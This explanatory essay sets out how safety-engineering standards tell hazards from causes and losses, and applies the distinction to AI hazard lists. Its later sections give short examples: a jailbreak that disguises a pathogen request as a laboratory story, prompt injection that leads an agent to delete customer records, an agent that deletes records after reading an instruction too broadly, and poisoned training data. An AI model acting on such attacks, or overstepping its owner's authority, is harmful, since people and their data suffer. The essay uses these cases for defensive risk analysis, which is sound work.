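# Causes, Failure Modes and Losses Labelled as Hazards in AI Hazard Lists

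## Losses, hazards and causes, and how to tell them apart

A hazard list records the dangers that the people responsible for a system intend to manage. Airlines, chemical plants and hospitals keep such lists, and AI developers now do too. The lists usually feed into a larger document, either a risk register or a safety case. A risk register is a table of risks with their scores, owners and countermeasures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

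Safety engineers distinguish between losses, hazards and causes. A loss is an outcome that people want to avoid, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the system that its designers can prevent and that could lead to a loss. A cause is whatever brings that state about. Lists of AI hazards often mix these types, presenting "jailbreak", "hallucination" and "bioweapon attack" as hazards of equal standing. A jailbreak is an attack on the system, using an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A hallucination is an error in the system's output, in which a model presents a statement as fact although it is false or unsupported. A bioweapon attack is a catastrophe in the outside world. Anyone acting on such a list would need to respond to each of the three quite differently.

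The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the strictest version of these distinctions. It is a practical guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, includes among the risk-management methods it describes to its members. Other standards define "hazard" differently, but STPA is a good starting point because its definitions make it hard to mistake one type for another.

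### The definitions

Analysts using STPA start by identifying losses, before they consider what might go wrong inside the machine. A loss involves something that stakeholders value, and it is unacceptable to them. Examples include death, injury, property damage, pollution, mission failure, a ruined reputation and a leak of sensitive information. To find the losses, the analysts identify the stakeholders (users, producers, customers, operators), ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. For example, if stakeholders value electricity, one loss is "loss of power generation". The method is not restricted to physical injury, and Leveson and Thomas expect people to use it for security and privacy as well. They also say that a loss should not name an individual component or a specific cause, such as "human error".

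In the handbook, a system is a group of parts that work together towards a shared purpose. The system boundary separates it from its environment, the outside things whose behaviour can affect it. Analysts choose where to draw this boundary. For example, a passenger sees an airport as a way to travel and a shopkeeper sees it as a supply of customers, so they would count different things as its parts. For engineering purposes, Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over.

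Once the system boundary is set, a hazard can be defined as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. One such set of environmental conditions is enough. The definition contains no probability, and a hazard need not lead to a loss every time, or even often. If a chemical plant releases toxic material on a day when the wind keeps it away from everybody, the release is still a hazard, because on another day the wind would carry it to where people live. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), defines a hazard slightly differently, as a state "for which there are conditions under which a loss can occur". Her examples are a runaway reaction and an uncontrolled release of chemicals.

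"Cause" needs a careful definition, because a hazard is itself a cause of a loss. Leveson sorts the causes of accidents into levels. The lowest level contains the events that lead directly to the loss, such as an uncontrolled release of toxins, which the same paper also gives as an example of a system hazard. The two uses are compatible, because an accident investigator looks for what produced the loss, including the release, while someone drawing up a hazard list looks for what could produce the release. In a hazard list, then, a cause is an event, flaw, attack or decision that can bring the system into a hazardous state. Leveson's upper levels include many examples, such as a bad valve design, an operator who does not notice something, production pressure and complacency.

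Attackers also count as causes. In their guidance on looking for causes, Leveson and Thomas include an adversary who blocks a command that would have prevented a hazard, or who injects a command that creates one.

A failure mode is a way a component or function departs from its intended behaviour. It is a cause if it can put the system into a hazardous state. Many causes are not failure modes, since a component can also create a hazard by correctly following a bad requirement.

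### Why the line falls at the system boundary

Leveson and Thomas explain the difference between losses and hazards with the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether people near the plant die in an accident depends on the release of radioactive materials, the distance to the nearest town, and the wind direction. The engineers can control the release, but they cannot control the wind and may not be able to control the town's location. The release is therefore listed as a hazard, and the wind and the town make up the worst-case environment in which that hazard leads to a loss.

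Safety engineering aims to eliminate hazards or reduce their effects, and nobody can eliminate something they don't control. Suppose a nuclear plant's hazard list includes "residents die of radiation exposure". This entry is accurate and important, but the outcome depends largely on conditions outside the plant, and the entry doesn't identify a particular condition for engineers to prevent. "Wind blows towards the town" is worse, because nobody at the plant can control the wind. "Radioactive material escapes" is a condition the engineers can work to prevent.

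Leveson and Thomas's appendix has a sample hazard list for a nuclear power plant. The hazards are a release of radioactive materials, a reactor temperature that is too high, the operation of equipment beyond its limits, and "Reactor shut down". Shutdown is on the list because it can lead to the loss of electrical power generation, which is one of the sample losses. It traces to no other loss, so if the stakeholders removed that one, the hazard would have to be removed too. Hazards on a good list can also conflict, since an obvious response to an overheating reactor is to shut it down. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank their losses, and because every hazard traces to one or more losses, the ranking carries over to the hazards.

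However, the boundary between a system and its environment can move. In the nuclear example, the distance between the plant and the people is part of the environment. At the Texas City refinery, where an explosion led to one of the accidents Leveson discusses, trailers stood too close to a process unit that handled highly hazardous material. The company could have changed that distance, so it falls inside the system boundary. An entry in a hazard list therefore can't be classified until someone has specified which system it belongs to.

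The environment can also act either before or after a hazard arises. Wind that carries a toxic cloud towards a town acts after the hazard and turns it into a loss. Lightning that disables an aircraft's electrical system, or a bird that flies into an engine, acts before the hazard and helps to cause it. Leveson and Thomas treat outside disturbances of this second kind as possible causes. These environmental events are not hazards of the aircraft or the plant in either case.

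### What a hazard must be, and the usual mistakes

Leveson and Thomas give three criteria for hazards. A hazard is a state or condition of the system, not a component-level cause or a state of the environment. It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it describes a state or condition to prevent.

The last criterion, that a hazard is a state the system should never enter, is needed because the middle criterion is very easy to meet. Almost any state can lead to a loss in a bad enough environment. Even an aircraft parked at a gate could be hit by a fuel truck. Leveson and Thomas use the example "aircraft in flight". Flight could also end in a loss in a worst-case environment, but it is not a hazard, because an aircraft must fly to do its job.

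One common mistake is to list causes, such as "brake failure", "engine failure", "hydraulic leak" or "operator is distracted", as hazards. This narrows the analysis too early. STPA leaves the search for causes to its later steps, in which analysts model who or what controls each part of the system, work out which control actions would be unsafe, and only then ask why anyone or anything might take them. Analysts who start from "hydraulic leak" have already settled on one cause and will easily miss less obvious ways of reaching the same dangerous state.

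Another mistake is to list too many hazards in too much detail. Leveson and Thomas suggest that anyone with more than about seven to ten should consider combining some, because reviewers struggle to see what is missing from a long list. Detail can be added later as sub-hazards. For example, "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" breaks down into problems of deceleration, acceleration and steering, such as insufficient deceleration on landing. That sub-hazard is much more specific, but it still leaves open why the aircraft is not slowing down.

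Another problem is vague or circular wording. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is uninformative because the list is supposed to establish what "unsafe" means. The entry should instead name the actual condition, such as the aircraft being out of control or too close to another one. Leveson and Thomas warn against "unintended" and "accidental" for the same reason. An entry such as "harmful output" on an AI list also has this defect.

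The remaining mistake is to confuse hazards with failures, which Leveson and Thomas associate with people who have used other hazard analysis methods. Many of those methods start by looking for faults and deviations from specified functions, which works only if the specification is right. The Mars Polar Lander's specification was incomplete. Its software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensitive sensors in the landing legs. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the false signals triggered the shutdown while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. The hazard "spacecraft reaches the surface too fast" would have covered this accident, but a list of component failures would not have, because it is hard to say which component failed.

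Leveson and Thomas offer a pattern for specifying a hazard, which consists of a system, an unsafe condition and a link to losses. In their example, the system is "Aircraft", the condition is "violate minimum separation standards in flight", and the linked losses are loss of life or injury, loss of or damage to the vehicle, loss of mission and loss of customer satisfaction. The elements can appear in any order, but all three are required.

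None of the four mistakes is writing a loss in the hazard column, perhaps because Leveson and Thomas thought the procedure prevented it by having analysts list the losses first and separately. But two of their own sample hazards look like losses. One is "UAV does not complete surveillance mission", which traces to the loss "loss of mission". They name a surveillance mission as one of the missions under that loss, and it is hard to imagine an environment in which the drone could fail to complete its mission without the mission being lost. The other, from their radiation therapy list, is nonradiological injury to persons, which traces to physical injury as a loss. These are teaching examples and do no great harm, but if Leveson and Thomas can make this mistake when illustrating their own definitions, others will too.

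### Five questions for any entry

The criteria and the advice on mistakes give a short series of questions that anyone can ask about an entry on a hazard list. A "no" to any of them helps identify what the entry is instead of a hazard.

1. Is it a state of the whole system? If not, the entry describes a part, an outside event or an outcome. Whatever comes before the dangerous state is a cause, and the unacceptable outcome that comes after it is a loss.
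2. Can the designers or operators control it? If not, it belongs to the environment.
3. Would it lead to a loss in some worst-case environment? If not, either the entry does not matter or the list of losses is missing something.
4. Must the system never be in it? If the system has to be in this state to do its work, the entry describes normal operation.
5. Does it avoid naming a component or a mechanism? If not, a cause has found its way into the wording.

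The last question often leads to rewording an entry, whereas the others lead to moving it. For example, "Aircraft too close to terrain because of a faulty altimeter" describes a real hazard with one of its causes attached. The remedy is to delete the faulty altimeter from the entry and list it in the column for causes.

The assessments below cover four entries, three from the handbook's discussion of hazards and one, "loss of life", from its list of losses.

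| Entry | Whole-system state? | Controllable? | Loss in a worst case? | Never to occur? | Free of component or mechanism? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Cause |
| Aircraft in flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Normal operation |
| Loss of life | No | Only in part | It is the loss | Yes | Yes | Loss |
| Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hazard |

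"Brake failure" is a failure mode of one component, and only one possible cause of a hazard such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and a little late, and in the crosswind the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. On this account, listing "brake failure" as the hazard and making the brakes as reliable as possible would not have prevented the accident.

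"Aircraft in flight" passes every test for a hazard except the requirement that the system must never be in that state, since aircraft are meant to fly. An entry like this can stay on a real list for a long time because everybody agrees that it is dangerous.

"Loss of life" is the easiest entry to classify and probably the hardest to take off a hazard list, because it is what everyone involved cares about most. It is a loss, not a state of the aircraft or plant that could lead to one. Whether it happens depends partly on the environment, and the dead may be passengers or residents of a town the designers never considered. Moving it to a separate column for losses does not make it less important, but analysts then have to identify which system states could cause the deaths.

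The separation entry passes every test, though it is less obvious that it describes the whole system. Separation exists only between aircraft, and air traffic control is responsible for maintaining it, so the system has to be larger than a single aeroplane. Leveson and Thomas call such properties emergent, meaning that they arise from the way the parts interact. This is a large part of why they insist on system-level wording, since checking each aircraft individually would not show whether they were properly separated. The entry also depends on the environment, as the definition requires. Two aircraft that break the standard may pass each other without harm, but they may collide if they are on converging courses in cloud.

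The question about components can be harder to apply than it looks, because some of the sample hazards appear to name one. The aircraft list includes a loss of airframe integrity, and the nuclear list refers to the reactor. It is more sensible to exclude such entries only when naming the part commits the analysts to one particular cause, although a strict reader would exclude both. An aircraft that has lost airframe integrity is in a dangerous state as a whole, and the entry leaves open whether fatigue, overload, a collision or bad maintenance was responsible. "Hydraulic leak" names one particular cause. Some entries will remain arguable, and competent analysts may disagree about them.

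### Turning a hazard into a constraint

Once an entry has passed, the next step in STPA is to invert the hazard, almost mechanically, into a safety constraint, which is a condition or behaviour that the system must satisfy to prevent the hazard. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "Aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects". Each constraint is linked to the hazard it came from, and each hazard to its losses, so that anyone can trace a requirement back to the outcome it protects people from. A constraint may guard against several hazards, and a hazard may need several constraints.

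Leveson and Thomas add another form of constraint for when prevention fails. If aircraft do violate minimum separation, the system must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a solution into the constraint at this stage, because the constraint specifies only what any solution must achieve. "Install a collision avoidance system" might be a good idea, but it rules out alternatives that could turn out to be better.

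Analysts define hazards carefully so that they can turn them into constraints. Leveson treats safety as a control problem. In this view, accidents happen when interactions among the parts of a system violate the constraints on its behaviour, and designers have to make sure that something enforces those constraints. They can't do this for a hazard that doesn't convert into a constraint.

Inversion therefore also gives a rough check on an entry's type. Inverting "aircraft in flight" gives the requirement that aircraft must not fly, which rules out normal operation. Inverting "loss of life" gives "nobody may die", a good aim that no engineer can design to directly, because the result also depends on the wind and the town. Inverting "brake failure" gives "the brakes must not fail", a sensible requirement that belongs in the specification of the brakes. But as far as Leveson and Thomas describe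 the Moscow accident, the brakes met that requirement and the aircraft still hit the embankment.

### The same confusion in aviation

This confusion did not begin with AI. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859, 2018) is guidance for the states and companies that run civil aviation. Paragraph 2.5.2.3 opens with a warning that people quite often mix up hazards and their consequences. By "consequence", ICAO means an outcome that a hazard can trigger. In the manual's example, an aircraft overruns a runway contaminated with something like water, snow or ice. The overrun, called a runway excursion, is a potential consequence, and the contaminated runway is the hazard. According to ICAO, defining the hazard clearly first makes it easier to identify what might follow from it.

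A 15-knot wind blowing straight down the runway helps an aircraft take off and land, but the same wind blowing across the runway may be hazardous because it can make the aircraft unstable. The immediate outcome could be a loss of lateral control, followed by a runway excursion and ultimately an accident. ICAO asks assessors to identify all the possible consequences and to distinguish the most extreme, the loss of human life, from lesser ones such as extra work for the crew or discomfort for the passengers. An assessor who listed only "fatal accident" as the hazard would leave out most of this chain, including the points where someone could intervene.

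The warning is good evidence that trained people in a mature safety field mix up the types often enough that their own guidance covers it, but it is not evidence that aviation and STPA distinguish the types in the same way. ICAO counts a condition or an object as a hazard if it has the potential to contribute to an accident. Its examples include extreme weather and volcanic ash, which STPA would treat as part of the environment. In the notes to an aviation hazard taxonomy, ICAO says that hazards are not accidents or incidents, but also that different groups have yet to agree on a common definition.

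ICAO treats a runway excursion as a consequence and tells people not to list it as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas include "Aircraft leaves designated taxiway, runway, or apron on ground" among their model hazards, and treat a wet runway as an outside disturbance that can help to cause it. Both sources separate the steps that lead to an accident, but they apply the word "hazard" to different steps. STPA's choice follows from its definition of a hazard. An aircraft that slides off the end of a runway onto flat, empty grass may not have caused any loss yet. In another landing that Leveson and Thomas describe, the wheels hydroplaned on a very wet runway, the thrust reversers would not activate, and there was a small hill at the end of the runway, where an excursion could more easily lead to a loss.

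## Other definitions of "hazard" and what each allows on a list

A runway excursion counts as a hazard under only one of the ICAO and STPA definitions, and neither definition is mistaken. This suggests the strongest objection to sorting AI hazard lists into types. An entry is wrong only relative to some definition, and official bodies use several. On this view, labelling is a matter of convention. If a company lists "jailbreak" as a hazard and a respectable standard allows it, the questions based on STPA show only that the company isn't using STPA.

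In a collection of official definitions hosted by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, the Council of Europe defines a hazard as a dangerous event or circumstance, while the European Commission's Joint Research Centre equates it with "the absence or lack of predictability". The entry *hazard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), allows people to name a hazard after its origin or the harm they expect from it, as in "crushing hazard" and "drowning hazard". "Bioweapon hazard" may therefore seem as acceptable as "drowning hazard".

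How much the objection proves depends on what each definition lets onto a list, and on what its authors needed it for.

### Products and medical devices

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC wrote Guide 51 for committees that draft safety standards. Its third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Harm is "injury or damage to the health of people", or damage to property or the environment. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and a hazardous event is an "event that can cause harm".

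For example, the mains voltage in an electric kettle is a hazard under the ISO/IEC definition. Someone who picks up the kettle when its casing is cracked is in a hazardous situation, and an injury from the shock is the harm. Mains voltage is not a hazard under STPA, which requires a hazard to be a state the system should never enter, because the kettle needs the voltage to boil water. ISO/IEC have no such requirement. They assume that every product includes hazards, and ask designers to eliminate them where possible and otherwise reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

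The definition also sets no limit on how far back a source of harm can lie. The Johner Institute, which advises medical device makers, points out that any element of a causal chain meets the definition. A faulty line of code, the wrong reading it produces and the overdose that follows are all potential sources of harm.

A jailbreak therefore qualifies as a hazard, although ISO/IEC have a more exact term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO/IEC ask analysts to assess such misuse in a separate step before they identify hazards. They separate hazards less strictly from hazardous situations and events, because the step for identifying hazards also covers foreseeable ones of both kinds.

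ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the same wording for "hazard" and "hazardous situation". It is meant to help manufacturers trace how a device could injure a patient, from the hazard through the hazardous situation to the harm. According to the Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, manufacturers still find it difficult to decide which term fits a concrete case. The standard's examples of hazards include electrical energy, thermal energy, biological materials, and incorrect information in manuals or on displays. The last example causes confusion because incorrect information, such as a wrong number on a screen, harms a patient only after somebody acts on it.

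The Johner Institute recommends that each organisation settle on one of two narrower definitions of a hazard. The first is misbehaviour of the system at its output, such as a surface that is too hot or a display of wrong information. The second is the last element in the causal chain before the hazardous situation. Suppose an AI medical assistant hallucinates a drug dose that is too high and a nurse prepares it. Under the first definition, the hazard is the false dose on the screen. Under the second, it is the excess drug in the syringe, and the hallucination is a cause. Both definitions fit the standard, so two manufacturers could correctly classify the same hallucination differently.

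### Vehicles and weapons

ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of the standard, reproduces the standard's definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item", where the item is the vehicle system under analysis. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, so damage to property does not count. A note limits the definition to the ISO 26262 series and gives Guide 51's wording as the more general definition.

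The restriction fits the standard's purpose of dealing with malfunctioning electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the series, excludes electric shock, fire and heat unless a malfunction of the electronics directly causes them. The definition also treats the malfunction as the cause of the hazard. If a car's software wrongly detects an obstacle and brakes hard on a motorway, the false detection is the malfunction and the unintended braking is the hazard. This is close to STPA's separation of causes and hazards, but the definition misses accidents in which every part works as specified, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

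ISO's companion specification, *Road vehicles* (2019), is for vehicles whose intended functions are themselves unsafe in some conditions. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes "feature abuse", meaning intentional alteration of how the system operates. Whether a jailbreak would count is arguable, since the attacker changes the model's behaviour without changing the model.

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), has the clearest separation of types outside STPA. It defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event", or a series of them, that causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. It defines the unplanned event as a "mishap" and a "causal factor" as one or more mechanisms that trigger the hazard. Contractors must record hazards and their associated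 mishaps as separate data elements in a tracking system, which is most of what a typed list requires.

Most of the mishap definition concerns unintentional death and damage. A department that buys weapons needs this limit, because a missile that destroys its target has worked as intended. The limit is a problem for AI lists, many of which are mainly about people who intend to do harm. If a terrorist plans an attack with a chatbot's help, the terrorist intends the harm but the developer does not, and the Department did not write its definition with that case in mind.

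### Disasters and AI incidents

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) maintains a terminology for governments preparing for disasters. UNDRR's *Hazard* defines a hazard as any "process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause loss of life", injury, property damage, social and economic disruption, or environmental degradation. This definition allows earthquakes, floods, viruses and factory explosions on a list. STPA would often treat UNDRR's hazards as part of the environment, since people can't prevent events such as earthquakes.

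That is sensible for the purpose. PreventionWeb's *Hazard* defines risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so a government that cannot stop a flood can still reduce the risk by moving people off the flood plain or strengthening their houses. UNDRR also notes that soil degradation and deforestation may be better described as drivers than as hazards, and it excludes armed conflict and related social instability. The UN's usage has nonetheless expanded towards deliberate acts, since the guide announced in UNDRR's *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025) describes more than 280 hazards, including cyberattacks.

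The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines "hazard" specifically for AI. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI hazard as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". An AI incident is an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to violations of rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, or harm to people's health, property, communities or the environment.

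These definitions were meant to support a common framework for reporting AI incidents and an online monitor that collects them. Defining hazards as events suits that purpose because people report things that have happened. The purpose also explains why Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. If an AI system tells a nurse to give a fatal dose and a pharmacist notices in time, the framework needs a category for the case. Under STPA, the near miss would be evidence that the system had entered a hazardous state.

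Under the OECD's clarifications, almost anything that comes before the harm counts as an AI hazard. They include AI-related risks that could lead to incidents, although the same paper describes risk as a function of probability and severity. They also include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, most of which STPA would call causes.

The definition depends on the word "incident", whose meaning isn't settled either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, and adopts a working definition that counts near misses as incidents. The pharmacist's catch is therefore an incident under that paper's definition but a hazard under the OECD's.

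### AILuminate's categories of content

MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, uses "hazard" in another sense. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the association's AILuminate benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. The benchmark has 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, defamation, privacy and specialised advice. Its official and practice sets each contain 1,000 prompts per category.

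Each category is defined by the content of a response, although many of the labels look like losses or real-world crimes. Under "indiscriminate weapons", a chatbot may describe biological weapons such as anthrax, but its response violates the standard if it enables, encourages or endorses making them. Annotators judge the response and use the prompt only for context. Ghosh and colleagues say that the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

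The categories are designed to let many annotators reach the same verdict, so they sometimes depart from safety in the engineering sense. For specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections, annotators check whether a response gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. A false statement about a medicine can therefore pass with a disclaimer, while an accurate one without a disclaimer fails. This rule is workable for grading, but it would be a poor way to find out which answers could injure a patient.

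Ghosh and colleagues say they follow the OECD's definitions, but they define a hazard in Guide 51's words, as a potential source of harm. They also note that hazard, harm and risk have distinct meanings, yet their overview of the benchmark describes nonphysical hazards as "risks". These inconsistencies don't change the grades, because annotators work from the category definitions. They would matter to a company that copied the 12 labels into its own hazard list without the definitions.

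### Jailbreak, hallucination and bioweapon attack under each definition

The table applies each definition to the three entries as they usually appear on AI lists, with no further explanation. Several definitions cover a narrower field than AI, so the table applies them as if they covered any system.

| Definition | Jailbreak | Hallucination | Bioweapon attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Fails: an attack that can cause a hazard | Fails: an error by the model, not a state of the whole system | Fails: a loss |
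| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Passes, though "reasonably foreseeable misuse" fits better | Passes if relying on it could injure someone or damage something | Unclear: a hazardous event if it means the release, harm if it means the deaths |
| ISO 14971 | Unclear: passes the wording, fails both of the Johner Institute's narrower definitions | Passes: incorrect information is one of the standard's examples | Unclear, for the same reason as under Guide 51 |
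| ISO 26262 | Fails: an outside act, not something a malfunction produces | Unclear: it may be the malfunction that causes the hazard | Fails: an outcome, and one that needs no malfunction |
| MIL-STD-882E | Fails: a causal factor | Unclear: a standing tendency could be a condition, but one false answer is closer to a causal factor | Fails: an event that follows from a hazard |
| UNDRR | Probably passes: a human activity, similar to the cyberattacks UNDRR includes | Unclear: a phenomenon, but hard to describe by location or magnitude, as UNDRR expects | Passes, unless it belongs to an armed conflict |
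| OECD | Passes: misuse that could plausibly lead to an incident | Passes: a malfunction that could plausibly lead to an incident | Fails: the incident itself |
| AILuminate | Fails: an input, and only responses count | Fails, apart from defamatory falsehoods | Fails: only a response that helps or encourages someone to make the weapon counts |

No definition clearly admits all three entries. UNDRR's comes closest, and Guide 51's could also admit them if "bioweapon attack" is read generously to mean the release of a pathogen. But UNDRR wrote its definition for governments. A government that lists a bioweapon attack among its hazards can stockpile vaccines and train hospital staff. An AI developer can do little about the attack itself, but it can control whether its model helps somebody prepare one. If it borrows UNDRR's definition, its list will describe a country's situation instead of its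 own product.

The definitions agree that outcomes are not hazards, so listing "Mass casualties" as a hazard is an error under all of them. ISO/IEC would call it harm, the Department of Defense would treat it as the result of a mishap, and UNDRR describes loss of life as something a hazard may cause. The OECD classes injury to people under incidents rather than hazards. "Bioweapon attack" is the same error when it refers to the deaths, as it usually does when a register gives it the highest severity score.

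Electropedia's "drowning hazard" still refers to a source of harm, such as a deep pond without a fence, and an inspector who reads the phrase knows to look for water. An AI developer could use "bioweapon hazard" in the same way if the list defined it as, say, responses that give usable help with making a pathogen, roughly as AILuminate's category does. A developer who reads only "bioweapon attack" doesn't know where in its own system to look.

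Among the definitions written for engineers, only STPA's clearly rules out "hallucination" as a hazard. Guide 51 and ISO 14971 allow it where it could lead to injury, and whether ISO 26262 and MIL-STD-882E allow it is debatable. A medical software company that lists "assistant displays incorrect information" as a hazard under ISO 14971 is following the standard's examples, so an STPA analyst who calls this an error is in effect asking the company to switch standards.

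Listing "jailbreak" as a hazard is an error under STPA, ISO 26262, MIL-STD-882E and AILuminate, but not under Guide 51 or the OECD's definition. A Siemens list defines AI hazards as root causes, so it can correctly include causes. The objection from convention is therefore right about many individual entries.

### Whether STPA's definition is the right one for AI

STPA's definition has three advantages for AI developers. It doesn't require a malfunction, so it covers a model that gives a poisoner the help he asked for. It also covers losses that someone causes on purpose, which matters when attackers are a large part of the problem. And analysts can turn every correct entry into a safety constraint by inverting it.

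STPA also leaves stakeholders to decide what counts as a loss. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, explain that system safety has traditionally been concerned with physical harm to people, property and, more recently, the environment. They argue that AI safety should add psychological harm, but not systemic harms such as the erosion of democratic norms, because current safety methods could not handle them and including them would stretch the field too far. On the traditional view, a hallucination that humiliates someone or deepens a depression leads to no harm, so it would not belong on a hazard list. Analysts using STPA could add psychological injury to their losses without changing the definition of a hazard. They could also add systemic harms, so STPA does not settle whether Fearnley and colleagues are right to exclude them.

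However, STPA defines hazards as states of a system, and developers of general-purpose models often don't build the whole system. One company trains a model, another puts it in a product, and a hospital decides who may use it. The model's developer may not know enough about the final system to write down its hazardous states. The worst-case test also excludes very little here, since even help with chemistry homework could, in principle, be useful to a poisoner. What counts as a hazard therefore depends almost entirely on the "never" requirement, and people disagree about which answers a model should never give.

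STPA's definition is a good choice, and probably the best of these definitions, for a list that developers or operators will use to decide what their system must not do. Risk registers and safety cases usually have that purpose. The definition is not right for AI in general, because other purposes need other definitions. An incident monitor that accepted only system states would struggle to process reports from users who know what happened to them but nothing about the system. A benchmark needs categories that annotators can apply to a single response.

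### Whether a list needs one definition throughout

A list needs to use "hazard" consistently, whether or not STPA's definition is right. The Johner Institute, which works with Guide 51's wording and so isn't arguing for STPA, warns that without a common understanding of "hazard" an organisation's risk file can become inconsistent, and people may then misjudge the probabilities of hazards and harms.

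Someone might jailbreak an assistant, get it to explain how to grow a pathogen, and use the explanation in an attack. A list might include "jailbreak", "dangerous biological advice" and "bioweapon attack" as separate hazards, although here they are steps in the same sequence. A reader who counts them as three dangers has counted the same danger three times. The list may also omit cases that don't involve a jailbreak, such as a model that never learned to refuse the request.

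A serious counterargument is that standards bodies themselves allow mixing. ISO/IEC include hazardous situations and events in the step for identifying hazards. ISO's standard for health and safety at work goes further. According to a note in ERA's *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, hazards can include sources of harm, hazardous situations, and circumstances that could expose people to injury. An AI company might reasonably ask why it may not also use one word for several kinds of thing.

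These permissions are limited, though. ISO/IEC group several kinds of thing in one step of the analysis but keep a separate term for each, so an analyst can still record which is which. Neither permission covers the harm itself. A list that followed Guide 51 exactly could include both "jailbreak" and "hallucination", but would have to record deaths from a bioweapon attack elsewhere.

The requirement also does not mean that every row must describe the same type of thing. A register can hold losses, hazards and causes together if each has its own column, as in the Department of Defense's tracking system. It cannot put them all in one column and leave readers to guess which is which. AILuminate meets this standard better than many registers because every category is a type of response, even though names like "violent crimes" and "privacy" do not suggest it.

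A company that chooses a looser definition than STPA's still has to write that definition at the top of its list, check every row against it, and move any that don't fit. If one column contains "jailbreak", "hallucination" and "bioweapon attack", at least one of them will have to be moved or reworded under nearly every definition in the table.

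## Causes listed as hazards: jailbreaks, poisoned data and design flaws

STPA excludes jailbreaks from hazard lists, although some respected standards would include them. The practical reason to exclude them is that a jailbreak is only one way to reach a dangerous state, so a developer who blocks jailbreaks may leave other ways open.

### From the attack to the loss

Suppose a man asks a public chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen. It refuses, so he hides the request inside a story about a laboratory, and the chatbot answers. The disguised request is the jailbreak, which is a cause. The hazard is the resulting state, in which the chatbot gives a member of the public usable instructions for making a pathogen. Deaths would be the loss, and they would also depend on things outside the developer's control, such as the man's skill and equipment.

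Now suppose he asks the question plainly and the chatbot answers it, perhaps because the developer never trained the model to refuse such questions, or trained it to refuse them only in English. Nobody has attacked the chatbot, but it is in the same state and the same deaths could follow. If the developer lists the hazard as "jailbreak", the obvious countermeasure is a filter for disguised requests, which might miss a plain one.

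Prompt injection is also a cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes it as input from a legitimate user or an attacker that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read later. An AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as email or file storage, might follow those instructions and delete a company's customer records. But it might also delete them because its owner told it to "tidy up the old accounts" and it took the instruction too broadly.

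Experts disagree about whether jailbreaks and prompt injections are the same thing. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of security problems, once equated direct prompt injection with jailbreaking in its *LLM01*. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them distinct techniques that can help each other. On either view, both are causes rather than hazards.

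In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious examples in a model's training data. For example, an attacker could add recordings of power line faults labelled "normal" to the training data of a fault detection model, causing it to miss real faults. Careless annotators who mislabelled the same recordings would produce much the same model.

| Hazard | A cause that is an attack | A cause without an attack | Possible loss |
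|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the public usable instructions for making a pathogen | Jailbreak | Developer never trained the model to refuse | Deaths |
| Agent deletes records without its owner's authority | Prompt injection | Agent misreads an ambiguous instruction | Permanent loss of customer data |
| Power line stays live with an undetected fault | Data poisoning | Annotators mislabel recordings | Wildfire |

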